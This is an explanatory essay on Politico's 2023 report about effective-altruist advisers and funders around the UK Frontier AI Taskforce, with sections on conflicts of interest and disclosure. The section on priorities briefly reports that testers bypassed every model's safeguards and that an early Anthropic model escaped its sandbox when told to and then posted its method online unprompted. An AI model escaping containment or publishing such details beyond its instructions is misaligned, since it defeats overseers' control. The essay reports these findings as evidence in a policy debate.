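# Politico's 2023 report on effective-altruist advisers in the UK Frontier AI Taskforce

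## The Taskforce and what Politico reported about it

In mid-September 2023, Politico Europe published "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans", an article by Laurie Clarke. Sunak was then the British Prime Minister, and "doomer" is slang for someone who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Clarke wrote about the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team that the government had set up that year to assess the risks of the most advanced AI models. She focused on people in and around the taskforce who had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with money and careers.

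The article came out a week after the Taskforce named its first advisers and partners, and about seven weeks before Sunak hosted the first global summit on AI safety. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism (EA) began with charitable giving. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities that achieve the most with it. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the founders wanted to calculate which cause saves the most lives, or does the most good, for each dollar.

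That reasoning leads to AI if one accepts two premises. The first is that people who will live in the future matter as much as people alive now. On that view, human extinction would be far worse than its death toll, because it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. An existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, can therefore take priority over malaria even if it is fairly unlikely. The second premise is that advanced AI is such a risk, because nobody has a reliable way to keep very capable systems following human instructions and values. Part of the movement accepts both premises, while others still work on global health or farm animals.

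According to Forlini, many effective altruists have taken jobs at the leading AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they both hope for great benefits from AI and fear great harm. Critics can therefore attack the movement, sometimes in the same article, for scaremongering about AI and for helping to build it.

By September 2023, effective altruism had a bad reputation in parts of the press. James Titcomb (2023), in *'This is his climate change'*, attributed this to the movement's focus on distant and uncertain risks and its close ties to FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had donated heavily to effective-altruist causes. The label has since become a political insult in the United States. In September 2026, the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

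Much of the money for AI safety work comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Moskovitz has publicly identified with effective altruism, and that Open Philanthropy gave $2.9 million in seed funding to the Horizon Institute, a non-profit that places fellows in US government offices. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* reports that the foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and that it also gave $2.4 million to Mila, the Quebec institute of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

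Open Philanthropy does not accept that this is a campaign of doom. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that much of its work rests on the belief that science and technology have greatly improved human life, and that on AI it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks and obtain the benefits. That is the funder's own account of its motives, and it does not rule out considerable political influence. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) found that several well-funded groups had appeared in the city within a few months, most of them with links to effective altruism and some with Moskovitz's money. Something similar was therefore happening in Washington when Clarke wrote about London, and Politico's American reporters began a series on it in October.

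### How the Taskforce began

The government committed an initial £100 million to the team in April 2023. It was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the general-purpose systems, trained on very large amounts of data, that power products such as ChatGPT. On 18 June the government announced that the team's chair would be Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had founded the concert-listing company Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural. He had also co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. He would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, who heads the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to the announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Ministers modelled the team on the Vaccine Taskforce and gave the chair delegated authority so that he could make decisions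 quickly. He also agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that build foundation models.

Earlier that year, Hogarth had written in the *Financial Times* of the need to "slow down the race to God-like AI", as The Record reported in *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. The government knew his views when it appointed him, and the June announcement already described safety research as the Taskforce's main work in the months before the summit.

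This was a quick change of direction. In March ministers had published a white paper that promised not to stifle innovation. Two months later, Titcomb noted, Sunak was talking about "guardrails" and pressing President Biden to back his plans for global rules. Anyone writing about British AI policy that summer had to explain the change.

The summit was to take place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat, led the preparations. In late September the government had still not disclosed the guest list, and the European Union had not decided whether to send anyone, according to Coulter (2023), in *EU considering whether to attend Britain's AI summit, spokesperson says*. In later evidence to UK MPs, a witness argued for the summit's timing and focus on safety on the grounds that AI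 was at an "inflection point" and the companies would release a new generation of models in 2024.

The government also disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation that September, the same month the Taskforce announced its own advisers. The board's eight outside experts had concentrated on present uses of algorithms, such as predicting welfare fraud. One former member complained to The Record that the Taskforce focused on generative AI and long-term national security, while the board had looked at tools already in use. DSIT replied that the appointments had been for a fixed term and that it was now drawing on a wider pool of experts.

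### The first progress report

Hogarth published the Taskforce's first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), on 7 September. It gave the team its new name and explained the reasoning behind the Taskforce. AI that can write software well might make cyberattacks easier, and AI that can model biology might help someone make a weapon. Hogarth wanted a neutral third party to test the models for these risks, because otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework".

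He named seven initial members of an advisory board, two of whom were AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning. Paul Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and then co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend.

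Three more came from national security: Matt Collins, a Deputy National Security Adviser; Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; and Alex van Someren, a former venture capital investor who was Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security. Another member, Helen Stokes-Lampard, was a practising family doctor and chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Clifford became the board's vice chair. He was also Sunak's joint representative for the summit, a co-founder of the investment company Entrepreneur First, and chair of ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research.

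The Taskforce's research staff were separate from its board. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, joined as research director and kept his university post. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who worked on deep learning and alignment, was to help plan the research programme before the summit. When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT had only one researcher with frontier AI experience, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD in April to join the department. Hogarth said Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of the department's efforts on safety. Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the team had more than 50 years of combined frontier AI experience. Some members had come from DeepMind and Microsoft, others from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human Compatible AI.

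Hogarth also announced work with six outside organisations:

- ARC Evals, ARC's evaluation project, assessed catastrophic risks from frontier models. It had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy themselves and keep going without human help. It was to work with the Taskforce on risks just beyond the current frontier.
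- Redwood Research, an AI safety group, was to contribute to the same programme.
- So was RAND, the American policy research institute, through a team that included Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton.
- Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, was to study where frontier AI and cybersecurity meet. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex, was in charge.
- The Collective Intelligence Project, which develops new ways to govern technology, lent its co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, to design tests of social effects.
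- The Center for AI Safety, under Dan Hendrycks, was to connect the Taskforce with the wider scientific community. In May it had published the one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics.

Both groups grew quickly. By 30 October, the research team had tripled its capacity and the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations, according to the second progress report (Hogarth 2023, in *Frontier AI Taskforce*).

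### What Clarke is reported to have written

The following account of the article rests on other publications and on readers who discussed it online, not on Politico's own text.

Politico's thesis, stated in its headline, was that people from Silicon Valley's "doomer" circles were influencing the Prime Minister's policy. Byline Times, which ran its own piece with the non-profit The Citizens on the Taskforce's conflicts of interest, referred readers to Politico for "further concerns" about ARC and the effect of these "doomers" on Sunak's agenda. It did not specify the concerns about ARC. Titcomb, writing nine days after Clarke, mentioned a recent Politico piece that had "laid out the strong ties to EA" and emphasised the movement's controversial side. He added that people close to the Taskforce had dismissed it.

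Members of the movement discussed the article on the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 September, in a thread that is now part of *James Herbert's Quick takes* (Herbert, 2023). Herbert, a professional organiser in the movement, thought the article had an underlying story of "a covert group exercising undue influence over the government". Because this is his wording and he was worried about the movement's reputation, it is better evidence of how the article struck its subjects than of what Clarke wrote. Another participant took the article as a warning about the movement's heavy dependence on one foundation, so Clarke probably discussed Open Philanthropy's money, though the comment does not prove it.

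The thread quotes only one sentence of the article's argument, that effective altruists "broadly believe super-intelligent AI should be pursued at all costs", despite the potential risks. (Superintelligent AI would far exceed human abilities.) Readers in the thread rejected this as false, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the story, because people who would pursue superintelligence at any cost are not doomers in any ordinary sense. It would have been easier to defend the weaker claim that many effective altruists want advanced AI to exist eventually and that some of them help to build it. But most who hold that view also think the systems must first be safe, a condition that "at all costs" leaves out.

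The error, if the quotation is accurate, does not affect the facts about appointments, because those do not depend on Politico. The government's own report lists Christiano as a member of the advisory board and a co-founder of ARC. It also lists ARC Evals as a partner, so the Taskforce was working with an adviser's organisation. The same report shows that Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety were partners and that the Taskforce had hired people with experience at both. The report never mentions effective altruism, and readers can judge these overlaps without knowing anything about it.

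It was Clarke's interpretation that these people belonged to a common movement and that the movement was "shaping" policy. A seat on a board shows access, but showing influence would require evidence that the government did something it would not otherwise have done. The dates do not fit well with a simple version of the claim, since ministers had settled on safety research and announced the summit by June, and the board appeared only in September. Advice can come before a formal appointment, and Hogarth's praise for Rajkumar shows how much one well-placed expert could affect a department with almost no expertise of its own. But the progress report does not connect Rajkumar with effective altruism.

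Fear of extinction from AI also does not identify someone as an effective altruist. Titcomb listed Bengio among those who endorsed the Center for AI Safety's statement, along with Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. A government that consulted prominent AI researchers in the summer of 2023 would have heard about existential risk from some of them, even if it had consulted no effective altruists.

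## The dispute over undue influence

The best argument against the Taskforce's advisers is that funding from a few donors could have narrowed the government's priorities, even if everyone involved was sincere and nobody conspired. Those donors had paid for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk, so when the government wanted advice on that risk, the obvious experts were people they had supported. On this account, the experts naturally favoured more work on the problems they had studied. The government then devoted its money and its summit to those problems, and had less attention left for biased algorithms, disinformation and the market power of a few companies.

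The Citizens made a harsher version of the argument in an October 2023 investigation, blaming the summit's agenda on "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy". It argued that large AI companies gain when officials worry about a distant apocalypse, because scrutiny moves away from the harm the companies' products already do. It also accused the companies of "pulling up the drawbridge" against new competitors after coming to dominate the market.

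The investigation did not discuss grant records that strengthen the critics' case. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants, mostly with money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It organised $1,274,000 in 2022 for Redwood Research, which became a Taskforce partner, and $171,000 in 2021 for the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, a group of British MPs and peers. Alpenglow, the London think tank now called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, received about $2.8 million over 2021 and 2022. Tallinn was therefore funding work aimed at British politicians two years before the Taskforce existed.

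### What The Citizens found, and what the funders' records show

The investigation examined four people: Matt Clifford, Yoshua Bengio, David Krueger and Paul Christiano. Its findings on Clifford and Bengio had little to do with effective altruism. Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, had raised £130 million from investors including the DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google had given Bengio's institute, Mila, three grants totalling $10 million since 2016. Google owns DeepMind, and the Taskforce wanted early access to DeepMind's models, so these ties would matter regardless of the two men's views on the far future.

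For Krueger, The Citizens listed five sums from what it called EA bodies, which add up to $2.34 million. Byline Times then reported that Krueger had "personally received" about $2.3 million. The funders' own pages describe something different:

- **$250,000 from Open Philanthropy.** Open Philanthropy recommended this sum, over four years, to Cambridge in America for the university to support Krueger's machine learning research.
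- **$200,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund**, a grant-making fund within the movement. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report describes up to $200,000 for doctoral students and computing at Krueger's new Cambridge lab.
- **$880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.** The fund's list gives $1,000,000, again through Cambridge in America, for Krueger's research group. The Long-Term Future Fund had arranged to get back the first $120,000 of any such grant, which probably explains the difference.
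- **$1 million from Open Philanthropy.** This figure is harder to confirm. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* names Krueger among the recipients but gives no individual amounts. Open Philanthropy's own 2022 page on the same funding put the total at $14,459,002 and did not name Krueger.

The fifth sum was $10,000 from the EA Foundation Fund. The Citizens overlooked a further $140,050, which Open Philanthropy recommended granting to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for its collaboration with Krueger.

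The Citizens' arithmetic was mostly sound, but Byline Times was wrong to treat the total as personal income, since the grants that can be traced paid for research. Those grants still tied Krueger to the funders. A new lab needs students and computers, and a professor who gets both from a few like-minded funders has a reason to keep their good opinion. But this doesn't show that the money changed Krueger's views, because the Long-Term Future Fund chose the lab for Krueger's existing record of work on AI safety.

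The claims about Christiano are better supported. The Citizens wrote that when Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, Christiano worked at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and lived with the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed all of this when it announced the grant. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei, another OpenAI researcher, advised the foundation and lived in the same house, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Citizens left out these details about Amodei, although by 2023 he headed Anthropic, another company whose models the Taskforce wanted to test.

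The insinuation is weaker because OpenAI was a non-profit in 2017 and the grant went to the organisation. The Citizens could not establish whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and DSIT did not answer when asked.

The grant announcement does support the critics on one point, that Open Philanthropy wanted influence and thought close relationships were a good way to get it. The grant gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, and Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. The grant went to a San Francisco company six years before the Taskforce, so it is weak evidence about what happened in London, but it does make the critics' suspicion reasonable.

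### Baroness Harding's objection

Hogarth faced a different criticism on 12 September 2023, a few days before the Politico article. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records Baroness Harding of Winscombe telling him that his advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She reminded him that Mary Warnock, whose report had shaped British law on fertility treatment and embryo research, was a philosopher, not a biologist. Harding did not mention effective altruism, and her objection would have applied equally to a board of AI researchers who dismissed the risk of extinction from AI.

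Hogarth asked for patience, saying he was eleven weeks into the job and would announce more members. He pointed to Helen Stokes-Lampard, the family doctor on the board, as someone with a different point of view. His main answer was that he would deal with national security first, because experts had warned of possibly large increases in cyber and biological risk, and build up other areas in parallel. He called this "a sequencing challenge". He also argued that security failures hurt ordinary people, citing the WannaCry ransomware attack, which he said had cost £90 million and disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts.

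Harding replied that he seemed to be building a single-discipline team. Another witness, the Cambridge machine learning professor Neil Lawrence, asked why the work was not being done in the Ministry of Defence if its purpose was security.

That is a difficult question for Hogarth's defence. He had just told the committee that the money would also help the government apply AI to public services, and a board of AI researchers and security officials was an odd choice for that work. The government was also disbanding its advisory board on data ethics that month, which made it hard to claim that present harms would be addressed next, because the board's members had been working on them.

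### The case for the defence

The defenders' best point is that the government had very few people to choose from. Rajkumar was the department's only frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived. By September he had ten people with frontier expertise, and he told the Lords that private companies were offering such people ten times as much to stay.

The Long-Term Future Fund's grant report supports him. Adam Gleave, who assessed Krueger's application in 2021, wrote that only one academic lab in the world, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, had a critical mass of people working on technical AI safety. The same round of grants paid $41,869 to an Oxford doctoral student supervised by Yarin Gal, who later became the Taskforce's research director. The field was so small that a government looking for people who had already tested models for dangerous abilities was going to hire from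 this network, whatever it thought of the network's philosophy.

Critics can answer that the donors helped to decide who the experts would be. Gleave also saw this problem, writing that effective altruism had influenced a large fraction of the people working on AI safety, and that this was a failure to reach the much larger pool of AI researchers. He hoped that labs such as Krueger's would fix it. The shortage was also limited to technical staff. Britain had plenty of ethicists, consumer advocates and trade unionists who could have sat on an advisory board, so the argument is a much better defence of Hogarth's hiring than of the board.

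The defenders can also point to the Taskforce's initial board, where three of the seven members came from national security, which weakens the claim that one movement had captured the Taskforce. The error in Politico's "at all costs" sentence also matters because, if members of the movement want companies to prove that their systems are safe before building them, their influence on a government does not obviously benefit those companies. One Forum participant noted, however, that some people in the neighbouring rationalist community do think superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future.

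### The argument inside the movement

Some of the most useful criticism came from Herbert, a member of the movement. On the Forum, he distinguished between an inside game, in which people seek change by working with officials, and an outside game, in which they campaign in public. He thought the movement relied too much on the inside game and that this made articles like Politico's more likely. He also objected on principle that it may well be wrong to try to steer society unless much more of the public takes part.

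Daniel Eth, who was a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund when it funded Krueger's lab, thought the article was "mostly just a product of success". He wrote that if Sunak had dismissed the risk and called for faster progress, someone would have published a piece about the Silicon Valley accelerationists behind his AI plans. He argued that a public campaign would also have attracted hostile coverage, because opponents call a lone individual a would-be tyrant, a small group a conspiracy and a large group an uninformed mob.

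Herbert did not think the three accusations were equally likely. He could not recall many reputable publications calling Black Lives Matter, Extinction Rebellion or #MeToo uninformed mobs. Eth pointed to Fox News and other conservative outlets, which many American voters trust. Herbert conceded that those outlets had called them that, but he thought the movement was a long way from being treated that way, and that a suggestion of conspiracy in Politico was worse.

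Eth is probably right that influence brings hostile coverage, but that would be true whether or not the influence was legitimate. Herbert repeatedly raised the question of participation, and in his last message he said he still did not know where Eth stood on it. Eth did agree that the movement should have more of an outside game. Another participant, Chris Leong, was content to keep the inside game as the priority because it had been "incredibly successful", as Politico had more or less alleged.

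### Did the network change policy?

Critics say the network swayed the government, while defenders say the government was already worried and hired people who shared its concern. Hogarth's evidence favours the defenders, because he said his instructions came from the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary.

Labour, which had not appointed the 2023 advisers, defeated Sunak's government in the July 2024 election and kept the institute that the Taskforce had become. When ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which moved it even further from the critics' concerns.

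This does not rule out earlier influence. Tallinn's grants to the parliamentary group and the think tank came before the change of policy, and an institute with staff and a budget tends to survive a change of government. Most likely, the network had more effect on how the Taskforce worked, including which tests it ran and with whom, than on whether ministers cared about the risk. Neither The Citizens nor Byline Times produced a document or a witness showing that ministers changed their minds because of these advisers.

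### Was the priority right?

Later tests have weakened the critics' 2023 claim that the risks were speculative in the case of cyberattacks, which Hogarth had put near the top of his list. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that leading models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, and that testers could get round the safeguards of every system they had examined. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

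Loss of control also looks less like science fiction. Anthropic disclosed that same month that a tester had told an early version of the model to break out of its sandbox, a closed test environment. It did, then posted details of its method online without being asked.

This shows that Hogarth was right to want government testers who understood these systems, though it doesn't show that AI will cause human extinction. The critics were also right that AI was already affecting people in ways that deserved attention. AISI also studied the kind of everyday effect that Harding had worried about. According to the 2025 report, a third of the people it surveyed in Britain had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year.

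The claim that the focus on catastrophe would benefit large companies has a mixed record. Britain has not passed a law requiring a licence to build frontier models, so smaller competitors do not face that barrier. But the large companies did get a voluntary testing system. They agreed at the Bletchley summit to let governments test models before release, and no British law requires them to. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had not yet given the institute that access. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Because the institute can lose its access, it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it examines, and they can cite its tests as evidence of responsibility.

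Donors in the network do not seem satisfied with existing checks either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now advertises on its website a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between rival AI labs, to look for security risks such as leaks and sandbox escapes before release. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million of it.

### Was the range of advisers too narrow?

Harding's objection has held up best, partly because it did not depend on anyone's motives. Hogarth himself treated the board as unfinished. AISI's later work on emotional support shows that a technical institute can take up wider subjects, but doing so does not give other people a say in what it studies or which risks it puts first.

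Whether the advisers were right about the danger is a separate question from whether the government chose them fairly. A judge who owns shares in one of the companies in a case may reach the correct verdict, but the losing side would still have a fair complaint. In 2023 people had to decide whether to trust the advisers before anyone could check their forecasts. They could check only how the government had chosen its advisers and whom it had left out.

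Expertise also has limits. A researcher can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon. But deciding how much of a £100 million budget should go to that risk, when the same money could protect people from a faulty welfare algorithm, depends partly on whose interests count for more, and the researcher has no special authority on that. For the same reason, critics who show that a board was badly chosen have not shown that it is wrong about the danger.

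## What advisers and funders should disclose

To judge a government's choice of advisers, people need to know what those advisers own, who pays them and where else they work. The public waited sixteen months for most of this information about Ian Hogarth.

### Hogarth's investments

The UK government mentioned the sale of Hogarth's holdings only in the notes to its June 2023 announcement. The sale was also meant to include holdings in companies that built safety tools for foundation models, but the notes included no company names or deadline.

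On 12 September, Baroness Stowell, chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, asked Hogarth how he was managing his conflicts of interest, particularly over his business that was still investing in start-ups. Hogarth replied that he had gone through every investment he had made with Sarah Munby, DSIT's Permanent Secretary (its most senior civil servant), and that they had agreed on measures such as selling investments. He pointed out that he was giving up valuable shares to do an unpaid job, but did not mention Plural, his venture capital fund.

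Hogarth also named no companies, although one of them was probably Stability AI, whose head of public policy, Ben Brooks, was another witness. Brooks had just told the committee that Stability AI particularly welcomed Hogarth's appointment. DSIT later listed the company among Hogarth's investments that fell directly within the Taskforce's scope. Nothing suggests that this connection affected what either of them said, but anyone listening would have wanted to know about it.

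Stowell told Hogarth that publishing the measures for his holdings would protect him. He agreed, but thought the companies' handling of the sales was a reason to wait until everything was complete. Stowell wrote to Munby on 22 September, and Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures. She would not publish it because it was commercially sensitive, but offered a summary. She wrote that they had examined his direct and indirect holdings and "are putting in place" suitable measures for each, depending on the business and the type of holding. By then Hogarth had been in the job for four months. The committee also questioned Munby in private.

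The House of Lords report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) found "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. The peers commended him for accepting a financial loss, but objected that the government had set no deadline for confirming the measures and had told the public too little about them. They had to cite his own website and Crunchbase, a commercial database, for his investments. They recommended that within six months of any appointment to a high-profile AI role, a public statement should confirm that the measures were complete. They cited Clarke's article in a footnote as a sign of public interest in Hogarth's position on AI.

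Hogarth's six months would have ended in December 2023. DSIT published the details in October 2024, in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. Krupa and Hersey (2024) noticed an update to the register on 18 October because it gave the end of his term (*Appointment of UK AI safety institute's chief due to end in December*).

The declaration, which DSIT updated in February 2025, names four investments within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold his shares in the first three, and in Faculty, an AI company that DSIT considered out of scope. The sale price was the value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he did not profit from any later rise in value. He arranged to gain nothing from his Stability AI shares. He also agreed to recuse himself from procurement decisions involving companies he had a stake in, and from Plural's investment decisions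 on companies within scope.

These terms were strict, and Hogarth would have been better off if DSIT had published them in 2023. Commercial sensitivity is a fair reason to keep a price private during a sale, but a poor one for not naming the companies or not telling the committee that he would stay out of some of Plural's decisions.

### What the rules require

DSIT applies the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies to its appointees. They must declare any private interest, including any held by close family members, that may conflict with their public duties or that people may perceive as conflicting. These interests can be financial, such as shares and salaries, or non-financial, such as an unpaid post, a membership or a close relationship.

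Financial and non-financial interests have different consequences. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* sets out his terms of appointment as the Prime Minister's AI adviser in 2025. He was required to withdraw from any discussion or decision in which he had a financial interest, and he should withdraw over a non-financial interest where it "might suggest a danger of bias". Somebody therefore has to decide whether an unpaid seat at a charity, for example, creates that danger, and the person who holds the seat is badly placed to judge.

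Conflict-of-interest rules also covered unpaid advisers. Hogarth took no salary, and Munby wrote that all Taskforce appointments came under DSIT's normal conflicts policy and, once they ended, under the business appointment rules, which govern the jobs people take after leaving government. On that account, Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and the other outside members of the board had to declare their interests to the department. Those declarations were not necessarily public, as The Citizens found when it asked about Christiano. Computer Weekly reported that, in its May 2024 response to the Lords, the government said AISI also required everyone joining its research unit to declare conflicts to the institute.

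Munby's assurances covered people with appointments but not partner organisations, so Redwood Research or the Center for AI Safety could help the Taskforce without the department publishing a list of their funders. Anyone who wanted to know who funded them had to search the funders' own grant pages, as The Citizens did for David Krueger.

### What Clifford's register left out

In the summer of 2024 Clifford led work on an AI action plan for the new Labour government. The review ended on 3 September, and nine days later someone requested his declarations of interest under freedom of information law. DSIT published one declaration on 10 October. In its *Response* (2024), it then formally withheld that declaration from the requester because it was now available elsewhere. The department also wrote that it did not hold a total number of the conflicts it had identified for the action plan.

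The declaration lists about 40 companies in which Clifford held shares directly. It also records that a family member was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit, and had been seconded to DSIT. So the department was willing to publish a non-financial tie to an AI policy organisation, even one through a relative.

In January 2025, Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported two omissions. Clifford had joined the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund focused on AI, a month before he started on the action plan. His company Entrepreneur First also held about 12 percent of the health technology firm Accurx for him and other investors. Accurx had earned at least £27 million from the NHS in four years.

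Clifford replied that the Hakluyt post was unpaid and that he had attended no meetings and advised on no AI company. He also said he had never worked on any health policy relating to Accurx. Democracy for Sale understood that he had told DSIT about both interests and that the department had left them out. DSIT said only that he had "declared all relevant outside interests with the department in full". The department first told the reporters that he had left Hakluyt Capital, while the fund's website still listed him. The fund then said he had stepped down that week.

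If that account is right, the adviser followed the rules but the department did not. *Democracy for Sale* quoted the Code as requiring board members to "declare publicly" their interests, which a private form does not do. When DSIT updated the register that February, it listed Clifford's unpaid directorship at Accurx but still put "None declared" under previous outside roles, although he had left Hakluyt Capital the month before.

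### Clifford's job at Anthropic

Clifford was still chair of ARIA, the state research funding agency, when he announced on 2 September 2026 that he was joining Anthropic. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported that he would be managing director for international affairs, leading the company's work with governments outside North America, and that he intended to keep the ARIA post. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*, reported that Anthropic had said the two jobs would not conflict.

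Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, disagreed. In the committee's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called it "a clear conflict of interest", because ARIA spends public money on research that often involves AI. She asked what assessment the government had made and whether ministers would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to solve.

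Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September, saying he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* also confirmed the resignation. He agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. According to the headline of Stan (2026), *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, the safeguards lasted five days.

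Officials had been working on the safeguards for longer. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Onwurah that officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed terms in August. Clifford was to stand aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and ARIA's information was not to be used to help the company. For the remaining two months, the department also banned new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic and required ARIA to report every fortnight on how it used the safeguards. McDonald asked officials to look for ways to improve how the department handles conflicts of interest, but did not answer Onwurah's question about recusal.

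Recusal works when a conflict affects a small part of someone's job. ARIA's chair would have had to withdraw from much of the agency's work on AI, and someone with a conflict that broad should choose one post or the other. The government had been stricter in 2023, when it had Hogarth sell his Anthropic shares. Some difference in treatment was reasonable because the Taskforce was going to test Anthropic's models, which ARIA does not do, but a full-time job is normally a stronger tie than a shareholding.

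### Geoffrey Irving's move to Resolution

People also leave government for organisations that the safety donors support. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI in December 2023, officially started in April 2024 and became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving announced a return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and plans to start an alignment research non-profit while continuing to advise AISI.

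The non-profit, first called Sequent, is now called Resolution. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, introduced Irving on its podcast as Resolution's co-founder and chief scientist. Resolution started in June 2026 and announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in the week of 10 July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Coefficient's chief executive called it the foundation's biggest grant for technical AI safety so far. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* sets out a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient was to be Resolution's only funder at first.

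Resolution also wrote that six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant, so the talks began by the end of May. Irving's post gives no leaving date, so it is unclear whether Irving was still on AISI's staff then. The post also doesn't mention any conditions that the business appointment rules placed on the move.

None of this is evidence of wrongdoing, and Resolution was more open about its money than most of the organisations in this story. But Irving's continuing advisory role should be publicly declared. A reader of AISI's research plans should be able to find out that one of its advisers runs a group with a single funder, and whether that adviser has any say in which outside researchers AISI works with. Irving also has a second interest to declare, because part of the grant is for Resolution to pass on to other alignment researchers.

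### Open Philanthropy's change of policy

Open Philanthropy was once unusually frank about such ties. In March 2017 it ended its page on the OpenAI grant with two sentences of "relationship disclosures" about Karnofsky's household and engagement.

Open Philanthropy gave up the practice five months later. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that it has generally not published such ties since August 2017, and that it removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It kept a few, including cases already discussed publicly. It said it made the change because some disclosures intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees.

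In its *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, Open Philanthropy asks the staff who investigate grants to list relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors who might create a conflict, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decides how to handle any conflict. It can have the investigator disclose the conflict to the people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or take the investigator off the grant.

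That is a reasonable way for a foundation to protect its own decisions, and a grant for a university lab's computers is no reason to publish details of a grant officer's romantic relationships. But it doesn't help outsiders learn how a government adviser is connected to the foundation. The argument for privacy is weaker when a grantee takes a public post, and the foundation should then at least share what it has on file with the relevant department.

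### Arguments for and against

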